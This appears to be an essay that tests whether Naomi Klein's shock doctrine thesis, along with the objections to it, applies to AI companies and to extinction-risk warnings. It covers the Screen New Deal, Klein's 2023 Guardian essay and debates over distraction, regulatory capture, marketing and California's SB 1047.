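# Naomi Klein's Shock Doctrine and the Critique of AI Risk Warnings

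## What The Shock Doctrine argues and how well it holds up (2007)

In *The Shock Doctrine* (2007), the Canadian journalist Naomi Klein argues that free-market advocates have used wars, coups and natural disasters to introduce policies the public would otherwise have resisted. Critics of the AI industry cite the book, or make similar arguments without citing it, because some of the companies that build AI also warn that it could end in catastrophe. These critics suspect that the remedies would give more power to those companies or to governments. Klein later wrote about technology companies in essays from 2020 and in a 2026 book.

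The warnings mostly concern existential risk from AI, the risk that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently ends humanity's control over its future. Safety advocates are people who believe advanced AI could cause catastrophe and who press for research, regulation or a halt to prevent it. Whether Klein's argument applies to them depends on what the argument is and how much of it holds up against objections from economists and journalists.

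### How the strategy works

Klein calls the strategy the shock doctrine. It starts with a shock, such as a coup, a flood, a terrorist attack or a bout of hyperinflation, that leaves the public in no condition to resist. Some people are dead or scattered, others are queuing for food or clearing out ruined houses, and few have time to follow what a legislature is doing. In an interview with Maclean's (2007), Klein also counted people who were disoriented because their view of the world had just collapsed, as after September 11, 2001.

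Klein described free-market think tanks in that interview as "idea-warmers" that keep proposals ready for a disaster. When one comes, the government enacts the proposals quickly, all at once if it can, before people recover. A few benefit, chiefly the buyers of public assets and the firms that win the contracts. Klein calls this treatment of disasters as chances for private profit and privatization "disaster capitalism".

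Klein finds the core of the doctrine in a remark by Milton Friedman, the University of Chicago economist and a leading popularizer of free markets, that "only a crisis - actual or perceived - produces real change". Friedman added that what people do in the crisis depends on the ideas that are lying around, so the task is to keep alternatives available "until the politically impossible becomes politically inevitable".

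The word "perceived" matters for crises that have not happened yet. If belief in a crisis is enough to make people accept change, then a forecast can have the same effect as a flood, even though nobody can yet check it by observation. The forecast may still be right, since Friedman's remark covers both true and false beliefs. But a warning doesn't drive people from their homes, which weakens the parallel. People who hear one still have their homes and their votes, and they can spend months arguing about whether to believe it.

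### New Orleans, Chile and Iraq

Hurricane Katrina broke the levees of New Orleans at the end of August 2005. By Klein's account, within days corporate lobbyists were in Baton Rouge, the state capital, pushing for lower taxes, fewer regulations and a smaller city without its public housing projects. Two weeks after the flood, a meeting at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, produced a list of 32 "free market solutions" for the hurricane and high gas prices. In *One Year After the Publication of The Shock Doctrine*, Klein (2008) cites the minutes and says the Bush administration championed many of the items. Three months after the flood, Friedman wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the ruin of the city's schools was a tragedy and also an opportunity. He proposed vouchers, public money that families could spend at private schools.

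The schools then changed much faster than the levees or the power grid were repaired. Klein writes that within 19 months, while most of the city's poor residents were still living elsewhere, charter schools had almost completely replaced the public system. Charter schools are publicly funded but privately run. Public school teachers called the plan "an educational land grab".

In *The Klein Doctrine*, a 2008 paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Johan Norberg disputes how much changed. Klein's figures have the school board going from 123 schools to 4 and the charters from 7 to 31. Norberg says those figures describe the period right after the storm, when the board was slow to reopen its schools, and that by September 2007 the board ran 47 schools and there were 44 charters. He adds that nonprofit groups run most charter schools and that Friedman had asked for vouchers, a different policy.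 "Almost completely replaced" is wrong by Norberg's numbers, but most of Klein's case holds up. Even on his count, charters went from about one school in twenty to nearly half in two years, and for much of that time many of the parents were not there to object.

Chile had two shocks, General Augusto Pinochet's 1973 coup and then runaway inflation. Chilean economists trained in Chicago cut taxes and social spending, freed trade, privatized services and deregulated, and Friedman urged Pinochet to do it fast. In Iraq after the 2003 invasion, the American occupiers tried to introduce mass privatization, complete free trade, a 15% flat tax and a much smaller state. Klein, who reported from Baghdad, calls these attempts a failure, so Iraq is better evidence of the planners' aims than of what a shock can achieve.

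### Exploiting, exaggerating and causing a crisis

These cases suggest three possible claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The most modest is that elites exploit crises that would have happened anyway, whether or not anyone wanted them. New Orleans supports it well.

A stronger claim is that elites exaggerate crises. Klein's introduction offers less support for this, since a flooded city or a military coup is severe without exaggeration. The nearest example is the "war on terror". The attacks of September 11 were real, but Klein argues that the Bush administration used the fear that followed to build a security industry with an endless mandate.

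The strongest claim is that elites cause crises in order to use them. Klein comes close to it in places, writing that regimes' worst abuses were "either committed with the intent of terrorising the public or actively harnessed" to prepare for market reforms. The first half of that statement accuses someone of creating the shock rather than only using it, and the direct evidence for this is thin, at least where economists are concerned. Norberg notes that Klein quotes just one economist, John Williamson, asking whether it might be good to provoke a crisis (a smaller one, of inflation) to win support for reform. Williamson asked this at a 1993 conference to start a discussion, but a page later Klein treats the idea as part of a global strategy. Still, the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz (2007) points out in *Bleakonomics*, a review for the New York Times, that she explicitly disavows a giant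 conspiracy.

All three claims have an AI version. A company might profit from public fear of AI, inflate that fear, or build what it warns about. Evidence that a company profits from the fear would not show that it inflates it, and evidence that it is building what it warns about would not show whether the danger is real.

### Objections and Klein's replies

In *Dead Left* (The New Republic, 2008), Jonathan Chait accepts that crises open the way to political change but calls the idea "banal and ideologically universal". He argues that liberals could not have passed the New Deal without the Great Depression and that communist revolutions have tended to follow wars. He asks whether a homeowner who had always thought their house badly designed would rebuild it exactly as before if a tornado flattened it. Klein answered that she knew this and had written about left-wing uses of disaster in several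 parts of the book. She also said that her book tour had included debates on how to turn the crises of 2008 into openings for progressive change.

If the left may use a crisis too, as that reply allows, then using one is not wrong in itself, and the charge has to rest on the public's lack of consent. Eric Klinenberg makes that charge in *It Takes a Crisis* (2007), a sympathetic review in Bookforum, where he writes that the reformers' agenda "would never survive the democratic process during ordinary times". Norberg denies that such policies lack public support. He cites a 2007 Pew survey in which, in 41 of 46 countries, more people agreed than disagreed that most people are better off in a free-market economy, and he names democracies such as Ireland, Estonia and Australia that liberalized quickly while voters kept returning reformers to office. General approval of markets is weak evidence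 of whether parents in New Orleans wanted charter schools. But it does mean that Klein has to show, case by case, that the public opposed the policy, and Norberg is right that she offers no surveys of her own.

The critics are more convincing than Klein about Friedman himself. Norberg traces the famous remark to the brief introduction to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, where Friedman's examples are failing communist economies and Western ones stuck in stagflation. Read there, the remark describes how people come to want change when the old ways stop working. By the "tyranny of the status quo" Friedman meant politicians, bureaucrats and special interests, whereas Klein takes the phrase to be about voters. On inflation, Friedman wanted governments to announce their plans "publicly in great detail" because an informed public would adjust faster, which is nearly the opposite of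 exploiting confusion. Klein replied that the book is about a broad ideological trend, not the actions of one man. That is a fair reply, but the remark is then poor evidence that anybody had a plan, even though it describes well how policy changes.

Norberg and Klein emphasise different dates in Chile. Norberg says that military officers, many of them hostile to radical reform, ran the economy at first, and that Pinochet backed the free-market economists only around the time of Friedman's six-day visit in March 1975, when inflation stood at 340%. Klein points to a US State Department programme that had brought more than a hundred Chilean students to Chicago, several of whom helped plan the dictatorship's economic programme before the coup. Both accounts can be true. If so, the plan was ready in 1973 but Pinochet did not adopt it for about a year and a half, which fits Klein's claim about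 preparation much better than her claim about speed. Even Chait, who thinks little of the book, calls Chile the closest fit to its thesis.

Klein's treatment of Iraq shows a more general weakness in her theory. If both success and failure show that there was a plan, no outcome could count against the theory. Chait observes that, by Klein's own account, the occupation authority had just three people working on the privatization of state industries, and that little privatization took place. Klein's explanation is that the authority was "too privatized to privatize Iraq". She treats other failures, such as the looting of 2003, as part of the design, and when similar mistakes followed in New Orleans, she took the repetition as a sign of intent. The New Republic review identifies a real problem here, though it is harsher than it needs to be in calling this the reasoning of a conspiracy theorist.

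Stiglitz is kinder, and his review is the most useful of the early ones because it judges the policies separately from Klein's account of how they were introduced. He calls her comparison of economic shock therapy with psychiatric electroshock "overdramatic and unconvincing" and says she oversimplifies in many places. But he finds her reporting from Iraq, Sri Lanka, Poland and South Africa convincing, and he thinks the economic case against the policies is stronger than the one she makes, because they were based on models that assume perfect information and perfect competition. Klein's own numbers on the damage are weak. She wrote that between 25 and 60 percent of the population becomes a permanent underclass in countries that liberalize. When Norberg asked for a source, she said the range combined figures from elsewhere in the book. Norberg replied in *Three Days After Klein's Response,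 Another Attack* that those figures came from at most four countries, often from a single very bad year.

### What happens after crises, on average

Before Klein's book, economists had already studied the idea that crises induce reform, which they call the crisis hypothesis. Drazen and Easterly (2001), in *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, tested it by comparing what followed extreme crises with what followed moderate ones. If crises do nothing to bring about reform, countries in extreme crises should not do better afterwards than countries in moderate ones. Countries did do better after extremely high inflation than after moderately high inflation, and the same held for the black market premium, the gap between the official exchange rate and the street rate. Drazen and Easterly found no such pattern for large budget deficits, large current account deficits or shrinking output. They add that the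 timing of foreign aid may help explain the results. Because the test measures how economies performed afterwards, it cannot show whether voters agreed to the reforms.

*Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues, 2021), a later study that looks at policies directly, finds less evidence that crises lead to liberalization. It tracks seven indices of liberalization, covering matters from tariffs to state ownership of banks, in 70 countries from 1973 to 2006, and compares the five years from the start of a financial crisis with other years. Crises made no significant difference in democracies, but in autocracies liberalization went backwards, which the researchers attribute to rulers who feared overthrow and wanted to please established interests. This fits poorly with Klein's claim that the complete free-market programme requires authoritarian or nearly authoritarian conditions.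 China after the Tiananmen massacre of 1989 also fits poorly. Klein presents the massacre as a shock that freed the Communist Party to liberalize, but Norberg cites an index of economic freedom on which China slipped from 5.11 in 1985 to 4.91 in 1990, and says that reform resumed only in 1992.

Averages of this kind count against Klein's larger claim that unrestrained market reform has always needed some collective trauma. They cannot refute the narrower claim that some people sometimes exploit a crisis successfully. They also cover financial crises, whereas Klein's cases include floods and invasions.

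The word "perceived" raises a further difficulty. In *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, a survey of this literature that shares its main title with the 2001 article, Mahmalat and Curran (2018) object that researchers usually define a crisis by a fixed threshold, such as a given rate of inflation. They argue that a threshold misses how a society perceives its situation, which largely determines how the politics of reform play out. The existing tests therefore provide almost no evidence about a crisis that consists mainly of a belief about the future.

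In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987, reissued in 2012), the economic historian Robert Higgs reached a conclusion that looks like the opposite of Klein's. He studied the United States through the two world wars, the Depression and the Cold War, and found that crises enlarge the state. Government takes on new powers and programmes in an emergency and gives up only some of them afterwards, so it is already larger when the next crisis begins. Higgs calls this the ratchet effect. According to a summary from his publisher, the Independent Institute, the US government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900 by conventional measures. Norberg cites Higgs to rebut Klein, arguing that crises expand the state rather than the market.

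Klein and Higgs both describe an emergency that weakens ordinary resistance and a change that outlasts it, but they disagree about who benefits. After September 11, arguably both the state and private companies did. Federal spending rose steeply, and much of the new security work went to private contractors. Klein calls this mixture corporatism and blames Friedman for it. Norberg agrees about the mixture but replies that Friedman opposed such favours all his life. For AI, Higgs's account is a reason to ask about state power as well as company profits when someone declares an emergency.

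### Five questions for an alleged case

Klein gives no test for telling the shock doctrine from an ordinary response to an emergency, but her cases and the objections to them suggest five questions.

1. Was the crisis real? In New Orleans nobody had to ask. With a forecast the question becomes how good the evidence is, and the answer does not depend on who benefits from the forecast.

2. Was the programme ready beforehand? The Heritage Foundation had its list within two weeks, and Chile's economists had theirs before the coup. Readiness proves little by itself, because competent emergency planners also prepare in advance. It becomes suspicious when the programme is older than the problem and would have been the same whatever the problem was.

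3. Was scrutiny cut short? This is where the missing consent would show. Useful evidence includes how long the legislature debated, whether the people affected were able to take part, and how hard the measure is to reverse.

4. Who gained? Firms and agencies can both gain, sometimes from the same law. A gain also needs comparing with what the same people would have received had nothing changed, since a company may ask for a rule that costs it money.

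5. Would the policy have failed without the crisis? Nobody can rerun history, so the best evidence is a record of earlier defeats. New Orleans has one. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that "Katrina accomplished in a day" what Louisiana's school reformers had failed to do in years of trying. Rules for a new technology seldom come with a record like that, because no legislature has had the chance to vote them down.

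## Klein on technology companies and AI, 2020 to 2023

Klein applied her shock doctrine thesis to technology companies during the coronavirus pandemic. In *Screen New Deal*, an essay published on the news site The Intercept on 8 May 2020, she wrote that "something resembling a coherent Pandemic Shock Doctrine is beginning to emerge". The title plays on the Green New Deal, a plan for large public spending on climate and jobs. Klein feared that technology contracts would use up the money for that plan and for schools and hospitals.

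Two days earlier Andrew Cuomo, the governor of New York, had announced that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, would head a commission on how the state should change after the pandemic. Schmidt said the first priorities were telehealth (medical care by video or phone), remote learning and broadband. The day before that, Cuomo had announced a partnership on education with the Gates Foundation and wondered aloud why the state needed "all these physical classrooms". He said the pandemic had created "a moment in history when we can actually incorporate and advance" Bill Gates's ideas. These announcements clearly illustrate Friedman's remark about crises and ready ideas.

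### The argument from China

Klein's main evidence is that Schmidt wanted much of this before the pandemic. He chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress. By Klein's account, both bodies existed mainly to call for much more public spending on AI research and on infrastructure such as 5G networks. Schmidt also held more than $5.3 billion in shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

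Schmidt argued that the United States was about to lose its economic lead to China, because the Chinese government was paying for high-tech surveillance infrastructure and letting Chinese companies keep the profits from its commercial uses. He made this case in the New York Times in late February 2020. The White House had asked Congress to double research funding for AI and quantum information science, and Schmidt proposed doubling it again. He did not mention health, though the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic two weeks later.

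Less than two weeks into New York's lockdown, Schmidt wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the government should make a "massive investment" in cloud platforms and 5G, and that schools should speed up the move to remote learning. In April he called the home schooling that parents and teachers had improvised "a massive experiment in remote learning". Klein calls this a rebranding, in which Schmidt gave a new reason for the same demands. In Democracy Now!'s *Screen New Deal* interview she said that Cuomo was offering billionaires a chance to put their "preexisting ideas into action", which was what she had meant by the shock doctrine.

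The passages she quotes match less closely than that. In February Schmidt asked for research money, much of it for defence, and in March he asked for online classrooms and cloud services. Both times, he called for public money and close partnerships between government and technology companies.

Klein also relies on slides from May 2019 that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, obtained from the NSCAI under freedom of information law. They include the line "mass surveillance is a killer application for deep learning". Klein presents them as the work of Schmidt's commission, but this is doubtful. EPIC (2020) described them on release as an "unattributed report". Winters (2022) writes in *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for EPIC, that a presentation on competition with China came from outside the commission, and this appears to be the same presentation.

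The slides, titled *Chinese Tech Landscape Overview* (2019), are also milder than Klein suggests. She told Democracy Now! that Schmidt's message was that America could fight back only by building "a China-style surveillance state". The line about a killer application describes how Chinese start-ups found their first big customer. The unnamed author asks how China's social credit schemes could "become draconian" and argues for cooperation between the two countries on AI. The author does treat American privacy law as slowing adoption, which supports part of Klein's worry, but this is an explanation of why China moves faster, not a recommendation that America copy it.

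### What became of the Screen New Deal

The commission finished its work in 2021, so the five questions drawn from Klein's earlier cases can be used to examine its results as well as its plans.

Everyone accepted that the crisis was real. Klein wrote that technology had a large part to play in protecting public health and that Schmidt was right about the danger of crowded classrooms. But she objected that nobody was debating the alternatives, such as hiring twice as many teachers, putting a nurse in every school or running the internet as a public utility.

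Klein makes a good case that the proposals were prepared before the pandemic. When someone recommends much the same spending in response to China in February and to a virus in March, it is fair to suspect that they wanted the spending first and chose the reasons afterwards. Telehealth and remote learning are less suspicious, since any competent official would have wanted more of both during a lockdown.

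It is harder to judge how much scrutiny the commission faced. Cuomo set it up himself, but New Yorkers were not too stunned to object. Newsday's *As Cuomo's billionaire panel seeks to 're-imagine' NY, critics flag concerns* reported immediate opposition from politicians and unions, and the president of the state teachers' union answered that schools needed social workers, counsellors and nurses. The Reimagine New York Commission's *Action Plan for a Reimagined New York* (2021) lists more than 40 listening sessions and similar meetings, and three surveys that reached thousands of people, but the commission's own account is weak evidence of scrutiny. Stronger evidence is that the proposals needed the state legislature's approval, as WMHT's *Cuomo Proposes High-Speed Internet Price Cap for Low-Income Families* reported.

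The proposals were not the ones Klein had feared most. According to a January 2021 list from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, internet providers would have to offer poor households a cheap, fast connection, telehealth would get wider coverage and reimbursement, and employers, including Google, would pledge to open up job training. Remote learning, one of Schmidt's three priorities in May 2020, was not among the commission's three areas of work, although the state promised to help school districts buy laptops and online teaching tools.

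The broadband industry fought the cheap-internet law in court for years. According to the Benton Institute's *New York starts enforcing $15 broadband law*, a district judge blocked it in 2021, an appeals court upheld it in April 2024, and it was due to take effect on 15 January 2025. Google and Amazon presumably gain when more households are online, so Klein had reason to expect some benefit for technology companies. But the broadband industry's long opposition makes it hard to call the price cap a giveaway.

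The gains look larger in Washington. The NSCAI recommended that federal spending on AI rise to $32 billion a year by 2026. *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO's Conflicts of Interest* (2022), a release from Elizabeth Warren's office, puts Schmidt and his business partners' investments in AI companies at more than $2 billion. Warren wrote of an "appearance" of profiteering. According to a summary on Slashdot, *Google's Eric Schmidt Helped Write AI Laws Without Disclosing Investments*, Schmidt's spokesperson told CNBC that he had followed every rule. The summary adds that he had disclosed his holdings only in a private filing. Winters writes that the commission kept its meetings and records closed until a court ordered it to open them, and later boasted of inspiring "hundreds of bills".

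Most of this had little to do with the virus. The commission's secrecy and its calls for money predate the pandemic, and the crisis that justified them was a forecast that America would lose to China. That forecast is a better example of Friedman's "perceived" crisis than anything that happened in New York. It also served as a reason to build AI faster and with fewer restraints, whereas safety advocates mostly issue warnings to slow or regulate AI.

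Klein suggests the programme might have failed without the pandemic, pointing to a run of earlier defeats. Local opposition had made Amazon drop its plan for a New York headquarters, Google's workers were refusing to build surveillance tools with military uses, and Alphabet's "smart city" on the Toronto waterfront was in constant trouble. But the Toronto project closed in the spring of 2020, in the middle of the emergency that, in her account, would overcome such resistance. The White House had also asked for the first doubling of AI research money before the pandemic. The essay therefore makes a convincing case that there was opportunism and that plans were kept ready, but a much less convincing one that the public lost its chance to refuse.

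### The Guardian essay of 2023

Klein turned to AI itself on 8 May 2023, in a Guardian essay titled "AI machines aren't 'hallucinating'. But their makers are". Engineers say that a chatbot hallucinates when it makes something up. Klein asked why they didn't call the errors "algorithmic junk" or "glitches". According to *AI's Greatest Lie* (Romero, 2023), her answer was that a word from human psychology lets the industry admit a fault while suggesting that its machines are on the way to human-level minds. She then argued that the industry's executives were the ones hallucinating, about what AI would do for the world.

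Murrell (2023), in *AI Builders and the Illusions they Promote*, lists the four hallucinations Klein had in mind:

- AI will solve the climate crisis. Klein thought it more likely to make things worse.
- AI will help politicians and officials govern wisely. This assumes that they are trying to serve the public good in the first place.
- The public can trust the technology giants not to break the world. Their record suggested otherwise.
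- AI will free people from drudgery. Those who lose their jobs to it would have no safety net.

Klein allowed that AI might help to end poverty and disease in a society organised around people's well-being. But she wrote that the current system exists to extract wealth, and that under it AI is "much more likely to become a fearsome tool of further dispossession and despoilation".

Klein offered "one hypothesis" for why the companies make these promises, which is that they are "powerful and enticing cover stories" for what may prove the largest theft in history. She argued that the richest companies in the world (she named Microsoft, Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon) were taking all human knowledge available in digital form and enclosing it in products they own. Many of those products would then compete with the people whose work had trained them without their consent. Her example was image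 generators, which companies train on the pictures of living artists and which can then imitate those artists' work.

"Hypothesis" is the right word for Klein's claim about cover stories. An executive can sincerely expect AI to cure diseases and still take an illustrator's drawings without asking, and that sincerity would make the promise a better cover. Klein's point about who benefits is stronger because it doesn't depend on executives' motives. It also doesn't depend on the technology failing, since the illustrator could still lose their living even if every promise on the list came true. Romero praised how Klein repurposed the word "hallucination" but left readers to judge the politics, while Murrell agreed with her on both.

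All four hallucinations are promises of benefit rather than warnings of extinction. Klein does mention warnings in a passage on lobbying, reproduced on the P2P Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* wiki page, but as something the companies ignored. She blames corporate money for the release of chatbots "despite the avalanche of warnings and known risks" and notes that the top technology companies had spent a record $70 million on lobbying Washington the year before, more than the oil and gas sector. She again cites Schmidt, this time for telling both parties that the West will fall behind China if serious regulation holds AI back.

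The essay also came out three weeks before prominent AI executives and researchers signed a public statement on the risk of extinction, so it was not a reply to them. Someone who thinks such warnings are a pretext needs a further argument, for instance that threats and promises both exaggerate the power of AI and so make the companies that sell it look more impressive. Klein's remark about the word "hallucination" partly supports this argument, but it concerns a name for software errors, and the essay alone is not enough to establish the larger claim.

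Klein's argument about AI resembles the 2007 book in that both describe changes made too quickly for the people affected to consent. Murrell summarises Klein's view that technology companies have long preferred asking forgiveness to asking permission. Google scanned books, Uber undermined the taxi trade and Facebook mishandled user data, and each got so far so quickly that regulators gave in. In New Orleans, charter schools opened before many of the parents had come home, and on Klein's account AI companies trained their models before legislatures or courts could decide whether the training was lawful.

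Klein's argument about AI lacks the shock that is central to The Shock Doctrine. No flood or similar disaster had scattered the public in 2023. If Klein is right, the companies were charming people instead. That brings her argument closer to an older complaint about salesmanship and slow regulators. It also changes the question of consent, because someone who chooses to use a chatbot has agreed to something, but an artist whose pictures went into the training data has not.

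### A quotation Klein never wrote

In July 2026 an AI-generated quotation that put the theft argument more sharply was circulating widely under Klein's name. Addressed to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, it accused AI companies of taking all human writing without consent, payment or credit: "You are not liberating human creativity. You are strip-mining it." Amy Goodman read it out on the news programme Democracy Now! on 30 July and corrected the record the next day in the programme's *Digital Doppelgangers* (2026), with Klein as her guest. The remark attributed to Altman that the quotation answered and the accompanying picture of Klein and Altman were also AI-generated.

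The fake fooled many of Klein's closest friends and colleagues because it was close to her real views. Klein said that when she first saw it she thought the words were hers, "because I have said things very similar". A line that sounds like her may therefore not be hers, and the only safe check is a dated text or a recording. This check is especially important for any claim that she dismissed fears of extinction, because writers are more tempted there to supply what they think she ought to have said.

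Careful editing doesn't remove the problem. In a Fortune article, *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) describes a book that went through five rounds of editing and still contained 26 quotations that failed checking. Searching may not help either. On the morning of the correction, Klein looked up "theft tech", the writer Astra Taylor's phrase, which Klein really had used, and Google's Gemini led her back to AI-generated sources for the false quotation.

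## Extinction warnings read as a bid for power, and the replies, 2023 to 2025

Eight days after Klein's Guardian essay appeared, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee how he would regulate his own industry. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and to say what rules they would make. Altman wanted "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by independent experts. According to Hendrix's (2023) *Transcript*, when Kennedy asked whether Altman could run such an agency himself, Altman said he loved his current job and would be happy to recommend other people.

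Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement is a single sentence that calls for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did the heads of two of OpenAI's main rivals, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The New York Times reported more than 350 signers in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*.

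Critics wondered why people who thought their product might kill everyone were still building it, and why they wanted a say in the rules. They have made four arguments, often together: that the warnings distract from present harms, that they help companies capture regulation, that they advertise the product, and that they create an emergency in which someone can claim exceptional authority. Each argument needs different evidence, and one can be wrong even if another is right.

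### Distraction from present harms

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) makes the distraction claim for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril doesn't cite Klein but compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who answered evidence of harm in 1953 by asking for more research. AI executives, on this account, respond by talking about bigger future harms. US government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the extinction warning in a speech and praised American companies' voluntary rules a few seconds later. Within months, Kayser-Bril writes, she was pushing to water down the EU's AI Act.

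The order of events is suggestive, but ChatGPT came out between the 2021 documents and the 2023 speech, and its release would probably have led anyone to list more risks.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such warnings distract the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

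The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than extinction whatever they had read. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this drop just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

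This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't make ordinary readers forget about bias or job losses. We can't infer much from it about legislators, because nobody in the study had to divide up a budget or a committee's calendar, and a senator can worry equally about two problems and still hold hearings on only one. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, had complained in 2023 of a shift in "valuable resources and legislative attention", which a survey of the public doesn't measure.

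The forum post *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, written at the end of 2023 by someone who works in AI governance and leans towards the safety camp, looks at some of that evidence. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. The Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's group $1.33 million that August, more than any earlier grant. But three of the four round tables on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit dealt with subjects related to extinction, which the post concedes is some evidence of crowding out.

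In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a late 2025 essay in Noema magazine, O'Sullivan reads the same executive order differently. O'Sullivan argues that the order mentions civil rights and labour but places its strongest duties on developers of very large models. This is a better form of the distraction claim because it compares what the order requires rather than how many topics it names. But the argument doesn't show that the order would have protected workers more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

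AlgorithmWatch's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, makes an argument that doesn't depend on Klein's. Müller and Spielkamp say that they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to a calculation in which even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by all the generations that would never be born, outweighs any harm to people now living. Anyone who calculates this way will always put extinction first, however worried they are about bias.

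The objection works against advocates who appeal to the interests of future generations, but many don't need to. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5%. Taken at face value, that means an expected loss of about 400 million people who are alive today. Müller and Spielkamp reply that such percentages are personal judgements that look like measurements. They are right, but they are then disputing the size of the risk, rather than whether warning about it is a distraction.

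### Regulatory capture and California's SB 1047

A 2023 article in The Nation accused Altman of attempting regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them, for instance to keep out competitors. He had threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over its planned regulation, while proposing to Congress a system in which only companies rich enough to invest in safety could develop AI. The article draws on the historian Quinn Slobodian's work on capitalists' attempts to escape democracy, rather than on Klein.

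*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) goes further, arguing that the dominant firms present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety and so gain "immunity from antitrust and privacy regulation". It calls this an observable consequence but gives no example. El Louadi, a management scholar in Tunis, follows Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two critics of the technology industry's power, and doesn't cite Klein either.

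Altman partly answered this criticism in his testimony, telling Senator Jon Ossoff that licensing should start above some threshold of computing power or capability, and that start-ups, researchers and open-source developers should face lighter rules. A small company would still need a licence once it grew into a serious competitor. But commercial interest doesn't explain the witnesses' positions well. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and a frequent critic of the industry, also wanted safety reviews before release, like those for new drugs. IBM, a long-established company, wanted rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself.

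In California in 2024, Senator Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to write plans for preventing catastrophes and submit them to the state's attorney general. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would also have let the attorney general hold developers liable for harm and required developers to be able to switch their models off. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement, co-sponsored the bill.

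Most of the large companies opposed the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill in California* (2024) describes long letters that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent to lawmakers. In a letter of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it opposed the bill and supported federal regulation. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill".

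Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he thought a law aimed only at the biggest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. In a California State Senate release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

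The companies' conduct is hard to explain if the extinction warnings were a plan to win rules that burden small competitors. The bill left small developers alone, much as Altman had recommended, and two of the three companies whose heads had signed the statement fought it. Safety advocates and AI companies are at least not a single lobby, since they took opposite sides on the bill.

A more careful version of the capture argument survives. A licensing requirement keeps out companies without a licence, whereas SB 1047 would have exposed the largest developers to lawsuits without protecting them from rivals. OpenAI could therefore oppose the bill and still stand to gain from a licensing agency. It may have preferred federal rules because one national law is easier to follow than fifty state laws, or because Congress might never pass any. But critics can't count support for regulation as capture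 and opposition to it as greed, because then no conduct could clear the companies. Jonathan Chait found the same fault in Klein's treatment of Iraq.

Some critics would answer that the bill was a mistake regardless of who opposed it. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of 81 papers on existential risk from AI, describes the bill's framing as "distinctly alarmist" and quotes the bill's aim of reducing the risk from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The review also reports the view that such bills steer American policy towards speculative threats and away from harms that people already suffer.

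Newsom partly agreed. He complained that SB 1047 ignored whether a system handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. But he also wrote in his veto message that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days. California's legislators had evidently found time for those bills as well as SB 1047. This counts against the distraction claim, although SB 1047 may have taken more of their time than any bill he signed.

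### Advertising the product

The Nation credits a third argument to Brian Merchant, then a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, who called the extinction warnings a marketing strategy. On this view, the warnings impress customers and investors because a machine that could end civilisation must be very capable. The article doesn't connect this argument with Klein. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a set of slides that collects such criticisms, adds that the media also profit from the story and that well-meaning academics may unintentionally promote corporate interests.

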